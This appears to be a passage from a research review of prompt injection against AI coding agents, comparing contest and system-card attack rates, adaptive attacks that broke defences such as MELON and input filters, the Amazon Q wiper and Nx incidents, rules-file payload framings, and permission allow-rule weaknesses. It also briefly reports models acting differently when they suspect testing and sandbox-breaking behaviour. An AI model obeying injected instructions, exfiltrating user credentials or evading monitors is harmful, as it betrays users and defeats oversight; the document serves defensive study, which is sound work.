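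Neither of them says that training is worthless, and the dispute isn't simply between the companies and their critics, since Xiangyu Qi of OpenAI is an author of both the GPT-Red paper and the contest paper.

Much of the disagreement is about what a low average success rate means. The average includes all the failed payloads an attacker tried before finding one that works, which she can then reuse. When Dziemian and colleagues re-ran successful attacks against the Claude or GPT model each had originally beaten, at least half worked again. Their 0.5% success rate for Opus 4.5 therefore measures how hard it was to find a working attack, and a user exposed to a working payload may face a much higher risk. Anthropic's results for Opus 5 also depend on whether one counts attempts or scenarios, since only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios.

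Such a search requires a good copy of the target's set-up. This requirement may protect a company's private assistant, but anyone can subscribe to a popular coding agent and test payloads in their own repository. Anthropic's point about unknown deployments is therefore weaker for coding agents, although the attacker still can't see each user's request or settings.

Limits outside the model also fail when an attack needs only the permissions the task requires. A sandbox can keep a coding agent away from the user's keys, but the agent has to edit the project's code, so the sandbox won't stop it from adding a backdoor while fixing a bug. Only code review or the model's own resistance to the injected instruction can then keep the backdoor out.

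## How often current models are hijacked

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a contest by Dziemian and colleagues, tested 13 models from nine developers under the same rules. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

### What counted as a success in the Arena

The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. Fifteen involved coding agents, 18 involved agents with other tools, such as shopping or healthcare tools, and eight involved agents that use a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. For the coding scenarios, the organisers cloned real open-source projects and started from conversations based on real coding sessions. Participants could write only where an outsider plausibly could, such as in a code comment or a pull request description. They saw the whole conversation up to that point and knew which harmful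 action they had to make the agent take.

In 32 scenarios, a program then checked whether the agent had taken that action, and a language model graded the agent's final reply. The attack counted as successful only if the agent had taken the action and its reply gave the user no sign of what had happened. Seven other scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

Because of the concealment rule, the published rates are lower than the rates at which models did what the attacker wanted. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those attempts also passed the grader, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. The more robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action 1% to 3% of the time. These higher figures are the relevant ones for harm that can't be undone. A user who reads an honest reply may be able to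 reverse a bad edit, but she can't take back keys the agent has already sent to a stranger.

### What the Arena found

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models date from 2025 and have successors. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 scenarios counted, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. The organisers excluded four other scenarios, which came from a trial round.

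Attempts to hijack coding agents succeeded 2.51% of the time, compared with 3.13% for agents operating a screen and 4.82% for agents with other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding conversations may have looked more like the models' safety training material because they were based on real sessions. If so, the lower rate reflects the realism of the test, and coding agents may not be inherently safer. The published margins of error, about 0.1 percentage points either way, are probably too narrow because one participant could make hundreds of similar attempts.

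More capable models weren't reliably harder to hijack. Models with higher scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, tended to have lower attack success rates, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and, with so few models, could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The researchers think a developer's training methods matter more than general ability. Within the Claude family, though, attacks succeeded less often against more capable models: 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5.

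The researchers also re-ran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, though there were only 44 such attacks. None of the tested attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked 1% to 5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and more than 10% of the time on every other model.

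So an attacker who doesn't know which agent her victim uses has a reason to develop her payload against the most robust model she can get. A defender learns very little about his own agent's robustness from finding that attacks collected on a cheap open model all fail against it. Some of the transfer between models may have occurred because contest participants could adapt an idea that had succeeded on one model for the next.

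### Why these are not the rates users face

Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as real-world frequencies. Their participants saw the agent's conversation and knew the names of its tools, which an attacker writing in a README usually wouldn't. The rates also can't be used to rank the products people use. The organisers asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally protect some of the models, and most of the models ran without extended thinking. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a small number of skilled people produced a large share of the successes. Each attack ran only once against each model, and many successful attacks failed when the researchers repeated them.

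The researchers call their figures an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack, which seems too strong. The participants' knowledge made their task easier, but some harmful actions counted as failures under the concealment rule. An attacker who reuses a working payload can also do much better than the average, as noted earlier.

Even a low hijacking rate matters when agents process thousands of outside texts a day, but only to the extent that those texts contain injections. The Arena put an injection into every conversation, so its results can't show how often an agent encounters one in ordinary work.

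### What happens when the attacker tries again

A success rate for one attempt says little about an attacker who can make many. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures that can be checked against this formula. They come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security firm that also ran the Arena. The benchmark uses very strong attacks, so a single attempt succeeds much more often than the Arena's 0.5%. The table compares the reported rates with the formula and with a simple alternative.

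| Attempts | Reported for Opus 4.5 | Independent attempts | Two groups of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The formula is close for ten attempts but far off for a hundred, because it assumes that every attempt has the same 4.7% chance of succeeding. That figure is an average over scenarios, some of which are much easier for the attacker than others.

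The last column assumes instead that each attempt has a 7.5% chance in 63% of scenarios, and that no attempt works in the other 37%. The average for one attempt is still 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. After ten attempts the attacker has probably broken many of the easy scenarios, and after a hundred nearly all of them. Further attempts then achieve almost nothing, because she can't succeed in the remaining 37%. With any mixture of easier and harder scenarios, the true chance after several attempts is lower than the formula predicts from the average.

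The close fit doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios were unbreakable, because a test that stops at a hundred attempts can't distinguish a zero chance of success from a very small one. If each attempt in those scenarios had a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the figure for a hundred attempts would rise only to 63.3%, but after 10,000 attempts the attacker would have succeeded in about 86% of scenarios.

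Anthropic's results for Opus 5 show the same clustering. In the coding test described earlier, about 45 of the automated attacker's 8,000 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, those successes would have been spread over about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but they came from only 13. In a test where the model operated a screen, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, about 15 in all. They all came from one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of attempts worked.

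Users are therefore less safe than the flattening curve suggests. An attacker who can choose her target will choose an easy one, and in the easy group of the example above, she has a 54% chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

The formula can underestimate the risk when an attacker sees how the agent responds and changes her approach, because a later attempt may then have a better chance than the first. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks in this way. The attacking model succeeded on its first turn 0% to 1% of the time, so a single-attempt test would have found almost nothing wrong.

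### The developers' own figures

Anthropic now uses a successor to the Arena with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on many models. In its July 2026 system card for Opus 5, Anthropic puts the attacker's chance of success at 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The figures for the model's predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. The scenarios mix coding with other kinds of work, so these rates are not specific to coding agents.

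Meta's Muse Spark was the most robust model from a developer other than Anthropic, and attackers broke it within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time. They broke GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which was already more often than against Opus 5. The rates within 15 attempts were higher for GPT-5.6 Terra, at 30.4%, and GPT-5.6 Luna, at 43.9%.

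Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, though some details of the method favour its rivals. It tested its own models without added safeguards, but tested the others through their public services, which may have safeguards. Anthropic also says the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because contestants had targeted that model when creating the attacks. The benchmark dates from early 2026, so its attacks weren't revised to beat Opus 5 or GPT-5.6. Someone who develops attacks against those models may succeed more often.

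In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Schneier (2026) concludes from these figures that developers are getting much better at blocking injection in specific cases, though he says preventing it in general is impossible. One of his readers disputed the general claim, arguing that the paper behind it is about jailbreaks and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The measurements can't settle this dispute because they cover only specific cases.

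Anthropic uses separate tests for coding and browser work. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with extended thinking on, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Coding, no added safeguards | Coding, with probes | Browser, no added safeguards | Browser, with Auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
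| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 0.09% (5 of 40) | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.41% (11 of 40) | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

An attack success rate measured on one kind of work may not hold for another, and neither may a ranking of models. Without added safeguards, Mythos 5 was among the most robust models in coding, yet nearly 30% of the browser attacks worked on it. Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in both tests in the table but worse in the benchmark of 28 scenarios and in the test with a screen.

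The table's coding and browser results also come from different kinds of attack. A program generated the coding attacks, while professional attackers wrote the browser injections and had ten attempts per scenario instead of 200. Anthropic kept only browser scenarios in which the model always saw the injected text, so the browser rates leave out attacks that never reach the model. The lower coding rates could reflect weaker attacks as well as stronger resistance.

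The safeguards differ too. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that can block actions, so readers can't use a browser result with Auto mode to judge how well probes alone protect a coding agent. Small differences in the table are also weak evidence. Attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 in 11 coding scenarios with probes on and eight with them off. The probes are unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference is probably variation between runs.

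Comparing results from different system cards is even riskier. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the news site VentureBeat reported an attack success rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a coding environment. In Anthropic's July card, the later Opus 4.8 has a rate of 7.03%. Either the later model was easier to hijack or the test had become harder, and the two rates alone aren't enough to tell which. Anthropic does change its tests, and it dropped an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models scored so close to perfect that it was hard to tell them apart.

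How often attacks on Opus 4.6 succeed also depends a lot on the kind of work it is doing. In the same card, when the model was operating a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

For Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test in the card. It also says that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested and is more likely than earlier models to follow at least some malicious instructions. As with Opus 5, refusal and resistance to injection did not change together.

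Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Injection tests would have the same problem, because a model that suspects a test might be more careful than it would be in someone's repository.

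### What other developers publish

VentureBeat compared what four companies had published on prompt injection around May 2026, when Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card appeared. Anthropic reported results for four kinds of work and, for some of them, showed how the attack success rate grew with the number of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card gave one score, for known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Meta had no system card for a closed model and used AgentDojo for its open models.

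That comparison suggests that no OpenAI or Google model had publicly available hijacking rates for coding after one attempt and after 200 at the time. Both companies have since released newer models, and the GPT-5.6 figures above are available because a competitor measured them.

A hijacking rate for coding tasks also wouldn't cover every way of attacking a coding agent. Attacks through rules files succeeded much more often in tests by Liu and colleagues.

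### What "over 85%" measures

Maloyan and Namiot give a far higher rate than any in the table. They write in their abstract that attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against state-of-the-art defences if the attacker adapts to them. They reviewed 78 studies and ran no experiments, and they rely mainly on *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) for adaptive attacks.

Nasr and colleagues tried to break 12 published defences, each with an attack designed for it. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers mostly used programs that draft a payload, score the result and revise the payload, with a large computing budget. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants.

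Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off part of the text with special symbols, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but attacks found by automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful payload presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task, so repeating the user's request didn't help.

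Ready-made attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, the training method by Chen and colleagues described earlier, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. Filters that look for injections did little better. The search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the payloads that got through contained nothing openly hostile, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of ordinary text.

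MELON, another of the 12, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, such as summarising the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON flags the call because it must have come from the tool outputs. An attacking program that searched for payloads without any information about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time. When the program had information about how MELON worked, it produced payloads that were inactive during the second run, and success rose to 95%.

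These results are strong evidence against the tested defences, but they don't mean that 90% of injections hijack a coding agent. None of the benchmarks Nasr and colleagues name involves coding agents, and some of the 12 defences guard against jailbreaks. The models tested included Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old. In the attacks on filters, the attacking program had access to the filter's suspicion score for each draft, which an outsider seldom has. Each success also came from a long search whose failed drafts don't lower the reported rate, whereas the Arena's rates count every failed draft.

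Zhan, Fang and colleagues got past all eight defences they tested in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with success rates above 50%. More than one team has therefore reached the general finding, although the success rate clearly depends on the defences and the attacks.

The figure of 85% is harder to trace. Maloyan and Namiot have a table of results for six filters that they attribute to Nasr and colleagues, but it doesn't match that paper. The table has 89% for PIGuard where the paper has 71%, and it includes TaskTracker, which isn't one of the paper's 12 defences. Two of the six rates are below 85%. Elsewhere in the review, the number refers to a benchmark of attacks on MCP, in which more than 85% of the 17 attack types worked on at least one platform. A type counts even if it fails on every other platform. Neither use of the figure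 measures how likely a coding agent is to obey a planted instruction, so it shouldn't be quoted as that probability.

The Arena's results are easier to compare with the studies of adaptive attacks when counted by scenario, because both then measure whether attackers eventually succeeded. Participants hijacked Opus 4.5 in 35% of scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 100%, although only 0.5% and 8.5% of their attempts succeeded, respectively.

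People may also find attacks that programs miss. On a selection of scenarios and defences, the automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Anthropic's coding figures for Opus 5 come from an automated attacker that draws on human insights. For earlier models, Anthropic also reported a live bounty programme in which people attacked the newest model directly, but it was still setting up the Opus 5 programme when it published the card.

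## How the payload's wording, place and errors decide the result

In July 2025 Amazon released a version of its Q extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code with a hacker's prompt inside it. The prompt told an AI agent to wipe the user's computer and delete their cloud resources. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, yet no account of the incident describes a wiped machine. Attack success rates average over many payloads, but the outcome for Amazon's users depended on how this one was built.

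### Payloads that don't run

According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker used an overly permissive GitHub token to commit code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, dates the commit to 13 July and the release to 17 July. Outside researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July, and it released a clean version the next day. As in the Nx attack a month later, ordinary code was meant to start the AI tool and give it the prompt, so this too is a borderline case of injection.

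AWS says the malicious code reached users but didn't execute because of a syntax error. Toulas mentions reports that it did execute, without doing harm. Both may be partly right. According to the vulnerability record *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the planted code runs when the editor starts the extension, but the error stops it from successfully calling Q's command-line tool. If so, some of the code ran, but no model received the prompt.

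SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports the hacker's claim that the wiper was deliberately defective, as a warning about Amazon's security. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the first report of the incident, judged the risk of wiped computers low, though the hacker said the same access would have allowed much more damage. If the claim is true, the error was deliberate, and the incident isn't evidence of how often attackers make mistakes. But someone whose attack had failed would also have a reason to make this claim.

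Whichever account is right, the attack failed before the prompt reached a model. A parser, the program that reads code before it runs, rejects a line with a syntax error, whereas a model can often work out what a garbled instruction was for and can repair a command that fails. When McCarty gave the first Nx prompt to Gemini on a Mac, Gemini's search command failed because it used options that macOS doesn't support. Gemini then rewrote the command without them and produced a list of 37,810 files.

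Gemini wrote the faulty command itself, since the prompt described only which files to find. An attacker who states a goal leaves the agent to write the commands, so a payload for an agent is hard to get wrong. Liu and colleagues mostly used payloads of this kind in AIShellJack, their set of 314 attacks on coding tools. In one attack aimed at cloud credentials, Cursor searched the whole disk, then just the home directory, and then listed the folder where such credentials usually sit. On the project where the researchers sorted the outcomes, fewer than 3% of attacks in any configuration started a malicious command and then stopped because of an error or a time limit.

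An agent's repairs don't always help the attacker. With two of the later Nx prompts, Gemini couldn't write its list to the location the prompt named, so it saved the list in the project folder. If the malware's ordinary code looked only in the named location, it would have found nothing to upload. The last prompt was written for Linux. Claude still ran the search it described on McCarty's Mac, but skipped several Mac-only folders.

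Attackers' mistakes are poor protection because attackers can correct them. A syntax error protects every user at once, but a single trial run would reveal it. The Nx attacker published at least four versions of the prompt in about two hours, which McCarty takes as a sign of testing on live victims. The broken version of Amazon Q was available for about a week, and AWS revoked the credentials only after finding the planted code, so the attacker may well have had time for a second try.

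### How much the wording matters

All the Nx prompts asked for roughly the same thing, a list of files that might be worth stealing, so McCarty's re-runs show how much the wording can change the result. He ran Claude and Gemini in an empty folder on his Mac, with the flags the malware had used to switch off approval prompts.

| Version | How the prompt presented the task | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
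| 1 | A search for cryptocurrency wallets and keys | Refused every time | Worked every time |
| 2 | An authorised penetration test (a security test that imitates an attack) | Worked every time, with 181,071 files in one run | Found nothing in one run and about 408,000 files in the next |
| 3 | A plain search for configuration files | Worked in 2 of 10 runs | Never worked |
| 4 | A similar search on Linux, leaving out source code | Typically found 89 files, though McCarty's summary gives 50% success | Wrote the list where the prompt asked in 2 of 5 runs |

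The version that Claude always refused was the only one that always worked on Gemini. The malware used the same prompt for whichever tool it found, so any change that made the attack work better on one tool could make it work worse on the other.

The wording affected more than refusals. In the failed run of version 3 that McCarty shows, Claude returned an empty list rather than refusing. He attributes this to limits on which files the tool could reach. Claude would also have returned an empty list if it had chosen to search only the current folder, which was empty. Many real victims got the malware through their code editor, where the current folder would have held a project. McCarty points out that even a search confined to that folder might have found credentials.

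His samples are very small. Two successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 51%, and for most of the other results he doesn't say how many runs he made. He also doesn't give exact model versions.

McCarty's results for version 2 seem to conflict with Wiz's, but the two can be reconciled. Claude never refused the penetration test prompt for McCarty, while the refusals in Wiz's data from real victims mentioned the security testing, as though that wording had put the models on guard. Those refusals show that the prompt sometimes failed, but not how often. If Claude refused it a quarter of the time, close to its overall refusal rate in Wiz's data, someone who ran it five times would see no refusals about 24% of the time. The models may also have changed between the attack in late August and McCarty's article of 11 September.

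Liu and colleagues varied the wording more systematically, testing 20 data-collecting payloads on Cursor in Auto mode, where Cursor picks the model. Their standard wording had a heading that made the payload a compulsory first step, then a claim that the step was for debugging. With this wording, 15 of the 20 payloads worked. Without the debugging claim, 17 worked. With the claim but no heading, none worked, and with hardly any framing, one did. When the payload was moved elsewhere in the file, 19 worked.

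Chance could easily explain the differences between 15, 17 and 19, but not the fall to zero. Cursor seems to have responded to the rank claimed for the step and hardly at all to the reason given. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that absurd justifications in forged reasoning worked almost as often as plausible ones. The researchers had removed openly hostile words from all their payloads because they expected such words to trigger refusals.

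In the Arena contest, no general kind of wording stood out so clearly. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. Forged reasoning worked most often (4.3% of the time), followed by instructions to suspend critical thinking (4.1%) and promises of rewards or threats of punishment (4.0%). The rate for all attempts was 3.2%, so choosing the best strategy improved a participant's chances only slightly. The strategies also overlap, since an average attempt used four of them, and some participants reused a favourite many times.

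An attack's specific wording mattered more than its general type. One group of nearly identical attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios, and 63 successful attacks were close copies of one another. A filter trained on general categories such as "threats" or "forged reasoning" may therefore miss the few texts that cause most of the harm.

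### Why rules files gave such high success rates

For AIShellJack, Liu and colleagues put their payloads into rules files from a popular public collection. They paired each of five rules files with a suitable open-source project and asked the coding tool to refactor the project (to tidy its code) according to the rules. In Cursor's Auto mode, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. On one of the projects they also compared two models from 2025 in two tools:

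| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

The payloads and models are the same in both columns, so the harness must account for much of the difference. Both products are closed, so the researchers couldn't tell which part of the harness was responsible. Small differences between cells mean little, because each test ran only once and the paper also gives 73.9% for Gemini in Cursor elsewhere.

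Even the lowest of these rates is about 16 times the Arena's 2.51% for coding agents. Several differences between the two studies contribute to the gap, some much less than one might expect.

The authority a payload gets from its location probably matters a great deal. Arena participants wrote in places that a harness delivers to the agent as data, whereas it delivers a rules file as guidance. The user in AIShellJack also told the agent to follow the rules, but this made no clear difference. When the researchers did not mention the rules in the request, or asked for a rewritten README, 18 or 19 of 20 payloads still worked, because the tool found and used the rules file anyway.

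AIShellJack also has a looser definition of success. An attack counts if the agent's commands match a fifth of the expected command, or any part of it beyond routine set-up. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks carried out the whole intended action. If that share holds throughout, counting only complete attacks would lower the range from 41–84% to about 37–75%. The Arena's rule that the agent's reply must hide the attack makes a bigger difference. Among the models for which Dziemian and colleagues give figures, 24% to 53% of the harmful actions also met that rule, so dropping it would multiply the rates by roughly two to four.

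The harmful actions differ too. AIShellJack includes many that resemble ordinary development work, such as listing facts about the machine, and these succeeded 91.1% of the time in Auto mode. Attacks that sent data out succeeded 55.6% of the time. In the Arena, the action was always clearly against the user's interests.

The Arena's rate also includes every failed draft from participants who were still searching for wording that worked, while Liu and colleagues used one wording throughout their main tests. In their experiment with 20 payloads, the standard wording succeeded 75% of the time, but the average over all five variants was 52%.

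Permission settings may explain less of the gap. Liu and colleagues let both tools run every command without approval, so their rates overstate the risk to a user who checks each command. But the Arena scored the actions the agent took, and Dziemian and colleagues describe no approval step either.

Attackers can also adapt a payload to tighter permissions. In a further test, Liu and colleagues used payloads to try to make Cursor write the harmful commands into the project's code. Of 314 attempts, 277 produced a file containing the malicious pattern. Such a file does nothing until someone runs it, but programmers routinely run their project's code.

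The age of the models can't be the main reason for the gap, at least for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both studies tested. It took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts across all kinds of work in the Arena, while attacks on it succeeded at least 41% of the time in AIShellJack. Newer models may well resist attacks in rules files better. Neither study isolated the effect of place, which would require testing the same payload in a rules file and a code comment, with the same model and scoring.

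Skills have the same advantage as rules files because a harness delivers both as instructions. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a scan of 3,984 publicly shared skills, in which the security company Snyk found critical security problems in 13.4%. Of the skills Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware. Publishing a skill required only a text file and a week-old GitHub account. These figures indicate how often a user might encounter a bad skill, but they don't measure how often an agent obeys one.

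### How the user's own request changes the result

Recent studies of injection through READMEs (Kao and colleagues) and skills (Qu and colleagues; Jia and colleagues) focused on the attacker's choices, such as where to put a payload and how to disguise it. *Beyond the Payload*, by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, kept the attack nearly constant and varied the innocent user's request.

The researchers poisoned 20 real repositories in four programming languages and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, four kinds of task. They poisoned a configuration file for set-up tasks and a test file for the others. The payload tried to send a planted secret to a server the researchers controlled, and the attack counted as successful only if the secret arrived. They ran every combination of repository, task, four styles of request, three sets of skills and rules, and two ways of hiding the payload, for a total of 1,920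 runs.

| The user's request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

Running the tests was also the riskiest task for Codex with GPT-5.5, the open-source agent OpenCode with GPT-5.4, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, which was the most resistant of the four combinations.

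Zhu and colleagues think an agent's task affects how it treats a file. In one repository, an agent setting up the project treated the configuration file as something to inspect, noticed the suspicious part and warned the user. An agent running the tests in the same repository treated the poisoned test file as something to execute and ran it without comment. The wider results show a similar difference. Agents that had read the poisoned file warned the user in 35.7% of set-up runs but only 11.3% of test runs.

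However, the payloads in this study were harmful code, so the attack could work without the model obeying any text. In the researchers' breakdown, 44.7% of attacks on test runs succeeded. The agent read the poisoned file in 72.3% of test runs, and the attack succeeded in 51.3% of those, so it must also have succeeded in over a quarter of the runs where the agent never read the file. Those cases belong with the poisoned environments described earlier. The study is good evidence that a user's request changes her risk from a hostile repository, but weaker evidence about injected instructions.

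The style of the request had a smaller effect. Very short, vague requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by about 29%, with a wide margin of error (2% to 49%). Zhu and colleagues suggest that a vague request could lower the risk by making the agent do less and never set off the payload, or raise it by making the agent explore more and find the poisoned file. Their data fit the first explanation better. Agents read the poisoned file about equally often with either style, and in the case the researchers traced, the agent with the short request ran two test commands instead of six and never reached the payload. Careless typing seemed to increase the risk slightly, but that could be due to chance.

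These results appear to contradict AIShellJack, where changing the user's request made almost no difference. The results differ because the payloads were in different places. A rules file enters the context whatever the user asks for, so its payload can take effect in every session, whereas code in a test file does harm only if something runs the tests.

An attacker can also design a repository around the request she expects the user to make. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* reports a June 2026 demonstration in which a repository with no malicious code of its own led an agent to compromise the user's machine through set-up steps that appeared normal.

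### Cleaning, marking, filtering and reviewing text

Some payloads contain characters that an editor doesn't display but a model still receives. A harness can easily remove most of these before they enter the context, although some languages and emoji need a few of them. None of the 314 payloads in AIShellJack used this or any other disguise, so removing invisible characters would have stopped none of them. The main benefit of removing them is that a person reading a file sees the same text as the model.

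Marking untrusted text as data can stop nearly all ready-made attacks, but it stopped very few of those that Nasr and colleagues found by automated search. Marking is also poorly suited to the places where coding agents are weakest. A rules file exists to give instructions, so a harness can't sensibly mark it as data, and the user wants the agent to follow the setup instructions in a README.

A user can instead write a warning into her own rules. Zhu and colleagues tested rules that forbade running unverified code and required the agent to ask before making network requests. The agent raised more alerts, but the attack success rate didn't clearly fall, and the alerts often came too late to stop the code. The researchers conclude that an alert has to block the action automatically, which the harness would have to do.

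Input filters did little better than marking against the same automated search. Rules files are especially hard to filter because the framing that worked best in AIShellJack, an instruction to run certain commands before anything else, can also appear in legitimate files. A filter can still be useful against an attacker who reuses a known text or, like the one behind Nx, doesn't test the payload first.

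When rules files and skills are reviewed as code, someone reads the whole file before first use and a second person approves later changes. This should work well against attacks like those in AIShellJack, whose payloads were in plain English under a prominent heading. Liu and colleagues recommend this kind of review, but they didn't measure how often reviewers would notice a payload, and they warn that programmers may not check long files line by line. Reviewers who read only file contents can also miss instructions placed elsewhere. The coding tool Windsurf once copied file names into its prompt, so a file's name alone could carry an injection.

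Test and configuration files need the same attention, even though few people think of them as instructions. Zhu and colleagues suggest light checks for routine edits and a stricter review of these files before anything runs. Such a review helps only if every change passes through it. At Amazon, the planted commit went straight into a public release, and the company learned of it from outsiders six days later.

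## Approval prompts, allow rules and trust dialogs

Once a model has followed an injected instruction, the harness still decides whether the resulting action runs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Approval to Abuse*, set out how it usually decides. An action runs if the sandbox permits it or if a stored allow rule covers it, and otherwise the harness asks the user. Let S be the set of actions the sandbox permits, and let Mᵢ be the set of actions that allow rule i matches. The actions that need no approval are then

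S ∪ M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ … ∪ Mₙ

The harness checks only whether an action is in the set of allowed actions, not what the action is for, so it runs a harmful action in the set just as it would a harmless one. Each new rule the user stores adds every action it matches to the set, including actions she has never seen.

Claude Code adds deny rules, which block an action, and ask rules, which force a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, it checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. Claude Code applies these rules outside the model, so a prompt injection doesn't change what they permit, even if the model follows it.

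### How one rule covers two uses

Suppose the agent setting up the cloned repository needs sample data from the project's website. It proposes fetching the data with curl, a program that sends and receives data over the web. The harness shows an approval prompt, and the user chooses to allow every command that begins with "curl".

Later, an injected instruction tells the agent to upload the user's access keys to a stranger's server. Curl can do that too, and the command begins with the same word, so the rule skips the approval prompt for the upload as well as the download. The user had only considered the download.

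A user could try to write a rule that allows only certain web addresses. Anthropic warns that such patterns are fragile, because the same request can be written in several ways and the rule may match only some of them. If an allow rule misses a variant, the user gets an extra prompt, but if a deny rule misses one, it fails to block a command the user meant to forbid. Anthropic therefore advises against treating a deny rule as a security boundary around a program.

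Rules for interpreters such as Python are even broader, because an interpreter runs whatever program it receives. Even a rule for one exact command may not limit what code runs. A project's files determine what its test command does, so a user who allows that command has allowed whatever those files contain the next time it runs. Zhu and colleagues found that running the tests was the riskiest of the four requests they studied, and an allow rule for the test command removes the approval prompt for that step.

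A stored rule also outlasts the task that prompted it. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, answering "don't ask again" in Claude Code applies permanently within a project for a shell command, but only until the session ends for file edits. If the user gives this answer for several commands joined together, Claude Code may save up to five rules. An attacker may also influence what the user is asked to allow, since Yang and colleagues found that untrusted text can affect which permissions an agent requests.

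### What each mode allows

A session's mode determines most of these decisions. The table compares the main modes in Anthropic's *Permission modes* with those in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as it stood in June 2026.
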